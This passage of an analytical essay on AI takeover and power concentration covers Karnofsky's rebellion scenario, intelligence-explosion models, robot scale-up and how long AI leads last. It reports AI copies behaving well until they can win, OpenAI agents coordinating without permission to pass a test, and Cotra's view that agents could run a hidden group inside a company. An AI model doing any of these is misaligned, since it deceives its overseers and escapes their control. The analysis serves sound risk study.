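Karnofsky's main scenario avoids this problem because people run the copies. Companies use AI throughout the economy, perhaps including in robots and weapons, because it is profitable. The copies behave well until they have a good chance of winning. He compares this to a revolution, in which people who have kept quiet for years start fighting within days once they see others doing so. Small signs of trouble beforehand might not persuade companies to give up profitable systems.

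International rivalry could make the resources easier to obtain. Governments that feared sabotage might build fortified AI sites with their own power supplies and small, isolated staffs. Such a site would make a good base for the AI systems running there. Officials might even help a rogue AI in an enemy country, because they would see wrecking the enemy's programme as a definite gain and a worldwide disaster as a remote possibility.

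### Would the copies act together?

The rest of Karnofsky's argument depends on the copies sharing an aim. He explicitly assumes they do, because he wants to know whether an AI rebellion could succeed before asking why one would happen. He also relies on this assumption to answer probably the best objection to his argument, that many companies and governments would have AI and could use it against anyone who misbehaved. He replies that a balance of power doesn't help if all the AI systems are on the same side. The objection still stands if half of them stay loyal to their owners.

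AI systems can be expected to cooperate for several reasons. Copies of one model can predict each other well, and developers train them to work in teams. If a flaw in training gives one copy a bad aim, the rest probably have it too. But similar systems can still have conflicting goals, as when rival banks instruct identical trading agents to beat each other. Systems that learn from their work may also become less alike over time. Sotala has suggested that to get the full benefit of a group of copies, developers would have to design them to share goals and lack self-interest. American and Chinese systems might have even less in common, since each country might train its own partly to defeat the other's.

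Evidence on this was scarce until recently. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July, large numbers of OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately, coordinated without permission.

The case shows that AI agents can form a common cause without anyone giving them one. They often helped each other when it did nothing for their own tasks, and some risked failing their own task to help the group. More than one model was involved, so cooperation may not require exact copies. This makes the shared-aims premise more believable than it was when Karnofsky wrote.

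This is much weaker evidence that copies would share the aim of taking power. The agents were trying to get passing scores on a test, and their interests coincided because many of them had the same kind of problem with it. METR did not examine whether they would have done anything worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The group also had conflicts, and one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong copy of the report, wanted people to know that agent's name.

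Cotra, one of the investigators, draws a darker conclusion in her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She writes that, compared with the misbehaviour known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company, though she doesn't predict a takeover by then. The group could recruit newer models as the company gave those models more of its work, and governments might by then depend on the same systems. The newer models would be more capable than today's, so her scenario isn't only about human-level AI.

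One commenter on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* argues that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to finish their tasks, and that cooperating helped. If so, the alliance should break up once the tasks end, whereas if Cotra is right, some of it should last longer. Researchers could test this by giving cooperating agents new tasks that don't reward helping each other. An alliance that lasts only as long as its tasks could still cause serious damage, but it would be poorly suited to governing the world.

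### Who could still refuse

The two routes differ a good deal in how many people they leave able to refuse. The replication route reduces that number directly, because every clerk, analyst or soldier whom AI replaces is one fewer person who could leak a plan or disobey an order. Whoever controls the model's training and instructions controls all the replacements. Some people outside the institution could still interfere, because a large AI workforce needs data centres, electricity and spare parts, often from abroad. But these people are far fewer than the millions who stopped work in 1920, and armed guards could watch many of them.

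Coupling leaves most institutions staffed by people. A general with a superhuman planning tool still needs colonels to agree and troops to obey. The replication route therefore concentrates control over how a country is governed in fewer hands than coupling does.

Coupling is the greater worry for attacks that need few people. A small group with an expert hacking tool, or one that helps to design pathogens, might do enormous damage without much help from others. A ruler could also use narrow tools to make refusal less of an obstacle without replacing people with machines. A program that predicted which officers were likely to disobey would let the ruler dismiss them before giving the order. It wouldn't have to be very accurate if the ruler didn't mind dismissing loyal officers by mistake.

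## How fast would change come, and would it stop at human level?

Replacing an army's clerks or entering a dozen industries takes years, so both routes assume that AI stays near human level long enough for someone to use it. It might not, because a company whose AI could do the work of its best researchers would probably first use copies of it to improve the AI. If the copies soon produced a system far better than any person, the usual superintelligence scenario would follow, and an advantage from human-level AI might last only a few months.

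The order in which AI gains its abilities could make this worse. Negele and colleagues suggest that AI may automate AI research before most office work, in which case a superhuman system could arrive before anyone had a human-level AI accountant to copy. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a blog essay, predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, working only on making itself smarter. Anthropic's platform, with 30,000 simultaneous agents, is already partway there in numbers, though probably not in ability.

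### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three ways AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI researchers find better algorithms and training data, so the next model gets more out of the same chips. The main delay is testing ideas and training that model, which takes weeks or months. In the chip-design loop, AI does the research now done by companies such as Nvidia and ASML. The improved chips still have to be manufactured and installed in data centres, so each round takes many months at least. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, which now take years to complete.

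One company could run the software loop alone, inside its own data centres. The chip-design loop needs the cooperation of a handful of suppliers in several countries, and the chip-production loop needs a large part of the world's industry. The software loop is therefore the most likely to cut short a period of human-level AI, and it would also be the hardest for rivals to notice.

### When the software loop speeds up

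Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but researchers find the easy improvements first. Forethought compares the two effects with a number called r: how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. If A is efficiency and E is all the research effort to date,

A is proportional to E^r

Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Each time efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many researchers. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, so

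time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1 the two effects cancel, and each doubling takes as long as the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if r is below 1, each takes more. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
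|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 months | 7 years | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 2 months | 3 years |
| 2 | 4 months | 8 days | 20 months |

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from past progress in algorithms that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025) then simulated the loop many times in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, with r ranging from 0.4 to 3.6 and a midpoint of 1.2. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. Three years of progress took the field from GPT-4 to the agents of early 2026, so another three might well be enough to pass human level.

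These probabilities are informed guesses. To estimate how much better software could eventually get, the researchers interviewed people about how far it could surpass the brain's efficiency. In the LessWrong discussion of the work, its author agreed that the uncertainty about this limit is far wider than the model allows, and that a wider range would raise the estimated probability of very large explosions.

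An r below 1 doesn't guarantee a long human-level period either, because in practice the number of chips keeps growing. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that each improvement can take more work than the last while progress still accelerates in calendar time. If AI does all the research and r is below 1, software progress eventually settles at

yearly gain in efficiency = (yearly gain in chips)^(r / (1 − r))

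If r is 0.5 and computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, as it has recently, automated research would make software efficiency grow 3.3-fold a year too. At the same r, human researchers whose total effort tripled every year would achieve only 1.7-fold growth. Automation would therefore roughly double the pace of software progress, even though the feedback loop would fade if hardware were fixed.

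### Experiments need the same chips

An idea for a better training method is of little use until somebody trains a model with it. AI researchers run on the same chips as their experiments, so a laboratory that doubled its AI researchers without adding hardware would leave each of them less than half as much computing power to test ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

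How much this slows the loop depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. The difference could be large, since the formula with ρ capped the speed-up at about 30 in one case and 4 in another. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this substitution in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips, but their findings were inconclusive.

The past may also be a poor guide to what happens when chips stop multiplying. Research led by Hans Gundlach found that much of the progress in algorithms has helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula:

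capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten. Raising A further does nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. Nobody thinks the real relation is this strict, but a milder version would make r look higher in the historical record than it would be on fixed hardware.

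Eth and Davidson conclude that workarounds could still allow a runaway loop despite the cost of experiments and the months needed to train a model from scratch. Researchers might try ideas on small models and predict how they would work on large ones. Better software also makes each experiment cheaper. A laboratory can sometimes improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch, by using additional training or better supporting software. For example, OpenAI's context-management features improved a model's performance on ARC-AGI-3.

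The first workaround fails for any method that helps only at large scale, since a small test wouldn't show the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues suggest settling the matter with an experiment, in which a laboratory could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and see which shortage slowed them more. This would be expensive, though replacing some of the people with AI agents would cut the cost.

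### What the laboratories measured in 2026

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. The company did not find a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. That is unsurprising, because even if the 26 per cent had taken no time and everything else had stayed the same, research and development overall would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast.

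In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. This claim too rests on the company's own measurements, and people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. OpenAI wants a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

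The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to an OpenAI chart that Willison reproduced on his blog. At $22 an hour, this buys 27 agent-hours, or roughly one agent working day and night. That is very useful, but the median researcher evidently doesn't have the equivalent of a laboratory staff.

Outsiders have found that agents are better at carrying out research than at judging what makes it good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate.

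The Decoder reports that METR used a task with a clearer score. Contributors to an open project compete to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated, very roughly, that each additional 1 per cent improvement took people 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500. It then let six AI models try to improve on the record of March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions, while by METR's estimate $10,000 of human labour would have produced an improvement of about 4 per cent.

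*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples, but only those on the low branches. If the comparison is right, an agent's results in its first week on a neglected piece of code are a poor guide to its results in the second year. However, a new model might be able to make improvements that the earlier one couldn't.

Cunningham and colleagues combine evidence of this kind into a test for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without more people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The test is whether

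r × (gain in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

The index rises 6.5 points when software efficiency grows 2.7-fold. Here r is set at 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. Each additional point must then raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

The researchers estimate that engineers' productivity has actually risen by about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the Claude model of February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, which is about 9 per cent a point, compounded over 16 points. The researchers think this is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, would be little more than 4 per cent a point.

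The threshold is more uncertain than it looks because estimates of software progress vary widely. The table shows the same calculation for several of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Implied r | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
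| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With tenfold growth, the 9 per cent reported by Anthropic's engineers would already be enough for the loop to sustain itself, but the 4 per cent from METR's survey would not. The loop probably wasn't sustaining itself in 2026. In a note for METR, two of the researchers call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

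The gain per point is probably also rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares choices that Claude and human researchers made during AI research. Claude's choice was better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for 2025 models.

In a 2025 METR pilot study, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about different events, because a system could build its successor no faster than people do now.

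The human-level period could be very short if it starts only when AI can do all AI research, but it could last several years if it starts earlier, when AI can do most office work while people still choose the research problems and recognise good answers. Measurements from 2026 look more like the early part of the longer period.

### Robots that build robots

Human-level AI could also bring rapid change by expanding the physical economy, even without a superhuman successor. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) divides this expansion into three phases. In the first, AI directs people, for example by talking an untrained worker through a repair, and output might rise tenfold in a few years. In the second, robots replace the people and build more robots, initially doubling in number about once a year. In the third, machines that assemble things atom by atom might double in number in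 days or weeks. Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* covers the same phases and argues that the case for a self-reinforcing loop is stronger in physical industry than in software. The third phase needs technology that doesn't exist, so only the first two are relevant to human-level AI.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) tests the yearly doubling with official statistics. He assumes AI that can do people's cognitive work and control robots, but no superintelligence and no other new technology. US government tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what machines and buildings it holds. From these he calculates how fast everything could grow together if robots did all the work and industry reinvested all its output in expansion.

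In a hypothetical industry where a dollar's worth of machines makes 80 cents' worth of new machines a year, and 10 cents' worth wears out, the stock of machines grows by 70 per cent a year and doubles in about 16 months. Today's economy can't do this because there would be nobody to operate the extra machines. Binder finds that the automated economy, using American production methods of 2017, would double roughly every year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but to well under two years. If half of output went to consumers, doubling would take 20 months.

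Change would be slower at first because hardly any of the robots exist yet. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, then two years to double again. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. He calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks, but this assumes it does work worth $30 an hour, day and night. A robot that replaced one person on a 40-hour week would take 25 weeks to pay for itself, which would still make it an excellent investment.

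*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into force, and current world supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

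They suppose that robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027. They think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Running around the clock, 10 million robots would work as many hours as 42 million full-time workers, but billions of people do physical work. The estimates are based on human managers and workers running the factories, so they leave out most of the feedback that Binder describes. They cover the years before that feedback could have much effect.

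Some objections to the industrial explosion matter less than they seem to. Binder argues that services people still provide, such as babysitting, can be expensive without stopping factories from building more factories. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, he assumes that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, so if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. There seem to be enough minerals, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

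A better reason for doubt is that the argument assumes AI able to do all remote work can also control a robot. Binder argues that remote work includes tasks needing spatial reasoning and real-time control, and that hardware isn't the obstacle, since people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the 1940s. But if AI learns manual skills years after office skills, as Negele and colleagues suggest, the physical loop would start later, and a working software loop might by then have produced superhuman AI.

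### Which route would move faster?

Coupling could probably begin first, because it requires less of the general system and fits the uneven progress that Cunningham and colleagues consider most likely in the near term. They distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which affect the wider economy. AI might improve quickly in fields where a computer can check the answer, while its judgement about people and organisations stayed ordinary. For as long as that imbalance lasted, its owner would have superhuman tools and a human-level system to direct them.

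Such a burst could also end early. By Amdahl's law, any part of training that AI can't improve would soon limit the overall gain. Some of the parts it can improve are close to a ceiling, since code that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can improve at most twofold. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They warn that it could turn into general progress if a narrow system being optimised for higher benchmark scores discovered a way for models to learn quickly in unfamiliar settings.

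Replication would be fastest inside the AI laboratories, which own the chips and don't have to persuade customers. Elsewhere it has barely started. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected a productivity gain of only 1.4 per cent over the next three. Binder thinks true human-level AI would spread much faster than past technologies, because firms already know how to take on skilled workers. Even so, it would probably take years to deploy an AI workforce large enough to change the balance between countries, while a new hacking tool could matter within weeks.

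### Stopping at human level on purpose

A developer might choose to stop at human level. Anthropic warns that AI able to build its own successors could increase the risk of people losing control of it. An owner who wants power has the same reason for caution, because a superhuman system it couldn't control would take away whatever it had gained. Human-level copies are already profitable, people can still check much of their work, and the chips that run them for customers aren't being used for risky research. The project that Barnett and Scher describe would deliberately stop at this level and seek an economic lead without more capable AI.

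Politics might also limit AI progress. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues quote. If progress depends on more chips, such opposition slows it.

Competition makes a voluntary stop hard to maintain. Binder argues that if one American state bans robots, the factories will move to a neighboring state, and if one country gives them up, another will gain the larger industrial base. He thinks some state or country would always accept them. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, he likewise argues that competition would make a low-growth policy unstable. A company that suspects its rivals of continuing in secret has a similar reason to continue itself.

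An agreement on frontier AI would be easier to enforce than one on robots, at least at first, because a few companies and countries hold most of the chips. The parties would have to agree on what counts as human level for systems that are very good at some tasks and poor at others. They would also have to stop the permitted copies from doing AI research, which looks much like other programming. Better software would gradually weaken any limit based on chips. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 1,200 in four years. Far more companies could buy that many, and inspectors could miss them much more easily.

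## How long would a lead last?

Better software keeps reducing the number of chips needed to train a given model, so rivals can match a leading model within months. But the leader may also have far more chips than anyone else, and its companies and armed forces may be better at using AI. Rivals need years to make as many chips, and learning to use AI throughout an economy could take even longer.

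### Models and methods

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, limit how far behind a rival can fall, because a rival with enough chips can always run the best one. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the last date on which the world's leading model had not been clearly better. The lag between that date and the day measured averaged four months, or six if the open model has to score strictly higher than the one it is catching up with.

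The lag seems a little longer in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar lag for GLM-5.3, the leading open model in cyber by October.

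| What was compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, short hacking tasks, mid-2026 | 4 months | AISI |
| Open and closed models, long simulated attacks, mid-2026 | Almost 7 months | AISI |
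| Open and closed models, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The true gaps may be larger, because companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves and open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but adds that private testers often run open models through outside providers, which may make those models look worse than they are. There is no clear trend. AISI's figure for cyber was down from a range of 6 to 10 months in 2025, while Epoch's general figure was up slightly from three months.

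In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI examines how companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay so close to them. It doubts that the smaller companies invent better methods, since the richer ones can run more experiments and pay researchers more. The smaller companies gain more from copying methods than from inventing them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But a company that copies a method still has to train a new model with it, which might take another three months.

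Training on a leader's answers is probably the most useful shortcut. People loosely call this distillation, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing it with Claude. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch guesses that distillation is equivalent to multiplying a company's computing power several times, which narrows a tenfold gap without closing it. Smaller copies perform worse. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 per cent on a set of doctoral-level science questions, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent.

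A leader could block distillation by refusing to sell access to its best model, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips. Theft would be faster than distillation and harder to stop, because a trained model is a file. Whoever stole it would close the gap at once, at least until the leader finished its next model, though they would still need chips to run the stolen copy.

### Chips

China's chip makers are much further behind than its model makers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, with as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. Measured by computing power, Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 per cent if the errors in both estimates favour Huawei. Huawei's newest chip has about half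 the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022.

The immediate shortage is of high-bandwidth memory. Before American export controls took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks, which Epoch expects to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese memory, its output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times as much memory as China could supply that year would cost over $40 billion and raise the share to 11 per cent. Even on an optimistic forecast of Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

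The gap between Huawei and Nvidia is an imperfect measure of the gap between China and the United States. Chinese companies also buy, rent and smuggle Nvidia chips, which narrows the national gap. But the comparison leaves out the chips that Broadcom makes for Google. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, those shipments reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice Huawei's output for the whole year.

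A change in US export policy could narrow the hardware gap faster than new Chinese factories could. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, argues for keeping the export controls. It estimates that if the United States sold China three million H200s, an improved version of the H100, in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. The American lead in hardware therefore depends partly on the government continuing to restrict such sales.

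### A few months behind, with far fewer copies

A country can be 26-fold behind in chips but only a few months behind in models because a developer needs just enough chips to run experiments and train one good model, and can get by with fewer by copying other developers. Running each additional copy of the finished model takes more chips. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that if AI could do most labour, the amount of AI a country could run would matter for economic power much as the size of its labour force does now.

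In Epoch's 2025 estimate for OpenAI, each H100-equivalent ran about 15 AI workers. At that rate, the chips Huawei makes in 2026 could run 13 million workers and Nvidia's could run 345 million, even if both ran the same model.

The weaker side can run more agents by choosing a model that needs less computing power. With a 26th of the chips in Stewart's estimates, a rival could still run 73 million agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, more than the leader could run on Claude Fable 5. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that most corporate AI work doesn't need the smartest model available, and that the five most used models on OpenRouter in July were all Chinese and open. The chip gap may therefore matter less than it seems for routine office work. But the leader can also download DeepSeek V4 Pro and run 26 times as many copies.

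Falling prices help the rival too. If a given level of AI ability becomes 13 times cheaper each year, as Roodman and Emberson found, a rival with 1/26 of the leader's budget could afford the leader's present workforce in about 15 months. At the slower rates that Gundlach and colleagues found, the rival would need up to two years. By then the leader would have a larger and better workforce. That advantage matters more in an arms race than in jobs of a fixed size, such as checking a country's critical software for flaws.

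### When progress speeds up

A four-month lag matters more when progress is fast. GLM-5.2 matched the best hacking models of February 2026, but in April two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, therefore judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest American models, though probably the most capable open model when it came out.

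Daniel Kokotajlo built a larger argument on this effect in "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage" (2019). By a soft takeoff he meant something like the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that since the industrial revolution, a 30-year technological lead would plausibly have been enough to dominate the world. At the faster pace, a lead of four months to three years would be worth as much, and leads of that length are fairly common.

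He later found a serious mistake in the argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. When everyone innovates ten times as fast, a leader needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and both gain 100 a year, so the leader is a year ahead. Then AI raises the leader's pace to 1,000 ideas a year. The leader finds 10 per cent of these itself and keeps them secret. The other 900 are public, so the rival gains them too, and could cover the old gap of 100 ideas in about six weeks. The table extends the example to leaders that find more of their own ideas. It assumes that the rival discovers nothing itself, which favours the leader.

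| Share of new ideas the leader finds and keeps | Lead just after the speed-up | One year later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 months | 2.7 months | 5 months |
| 30% | 1.7 months | 7 months | 17 months |
| 50% | 2.4 months | 14 months | 38 months |

Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a several-year takeoff would probably get a decisive advantage. In this example, such a company would be 1,000 ideas ahead after three years, which equals ten years of progress at the old pace. That is a very large lead, but only a third of the 30 years he started from.

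In the discussion under the review, one reader asked whether domination depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". If it does, his original conclusion partly holds, because even the leader in the top row of the table doubles its lead in ideas within a year. Another reader thought that spying and leaks depend on people, and so might not speed up as much as research. That would let a leader keep more of its ideas secret. Kokotajlo agreed but wasn't sure the effect would be large enough.

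Secrecy also costs money, since a company that doesn't sell its innovations may lose to competitors that do. Paul Christiano accepted that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't need to fight the US government if it could take control through lobbying and activism.

The argument depends on progress at least ten times as fast as usual, and AI companies measured nothing close to that in 2026. At today's pace, a four-month lead amounts to about four months of ordinary progress.

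### Being first or using it widely

Ideas and chips matter only if somebody uses them. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the advantage from technologies used throughout the economy, such as electricity or computers, goes to the country that adopts them most widely over several decades. He thinks historians and governments have paid too much attention to which country invents a technology or dominates a new industry.

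Ding's main cases are three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through American industry, helped by colleges that trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan overtook American companies in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs. It didn't, Ding argues, because American companies adopted computers more widely and had more people trained to work with them. He also attributes Britain's lead in the first industrial revolution more to its large supply of skilled mechanics than to superior science.

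Suppose a leader's AI raises productivity by 50 per cent wherever people use it, and it reaches 10 per cent of the economy. Productivity across the whole economy then rises by 5 per cent. A rival whose older models raise productivity by only 40 per cent, but reach 30 per cent of the economy, gains 12 per cent. Differences in adoption this large could outweigh a four-month lead in models.

Ding's theory explains changes over decades, but a hacking tool could do its damage within weeks. His cases also concern technologies that needed many trained people to install and run them, but human-level AI might supply much of that expertise itself. A country with few engineers could then adopt AI faster than it adopted computers. The country would still need chips for every AI worker, so wide use depends on hardware more than Ding's emphasis on skills suggests.

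Current figures don't show who is ahead in using AI. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI, but they also charge much less. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Revenue figures also miss the use of open models that companies run on their own machines. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. If they are right, the best American models may be spreading AI through other economies by way of the cheaper models that copy them.

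### Sabotage and riding it out

A rival that couldn't catch up might try to hold the leader back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will sabotage any project that looks likely to give one country control over the rest. Rivals could begin by spying on the project and covertly spoiling its training runs. If that failed, they could attack its power supply or bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect this threat to deter every state from openly bidding for dominance. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

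Sabotage works best against a lead in models and badly against a lead in chips. If a leader is four months ahead and loses three months of training to an attack, its lead shrinks to one month. But a leader with 26 times its rival's computing power would still have 23 times as much after losing a tenth of its data centres.

A rival threatening to attack also needs a recognisable moment to strike. A single training run aimed at superintelligence might provide one, but a growing AI workforce would not, because the same data centres would be serving banks and hospitals at home and abroad. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Attacking enough of it to matter would mean attacking a large part of the American economy. A rival would be unlikely to risk that to stop an advantage that builds up over years, so this kind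 of deterrence seems to offer little protection against the replication route.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to live through the arrival of AGI, whoever develops it first. Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race is dangerous, and that countries are racing because they expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The idea comes from the Cold War, when nuclear forces able to survive a first strike helped stabilise the rivalry by removing much of the reward for striking first.

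A country can ride out a rival's lead, without shortening it, by making sure the rival can't do anything irreversible while it lasts. That looks much easier against human-level AI than against a superintelligence. An economic lead takes years to build, and the threat of retaliation still protects countries with nuclear weapons. A country would most urgently need to prepare for hacking. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Because the model is open, a country could face this problem even if no rival had a secret lead. Riding out a better attacker would depend on routine improvements such as delivering fixes faster.

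### Which route's lead would last longer?

Nobody has compared how long leads from the two routes last, so the answer has to be inferred from how fast rivals have copied each ingredient.

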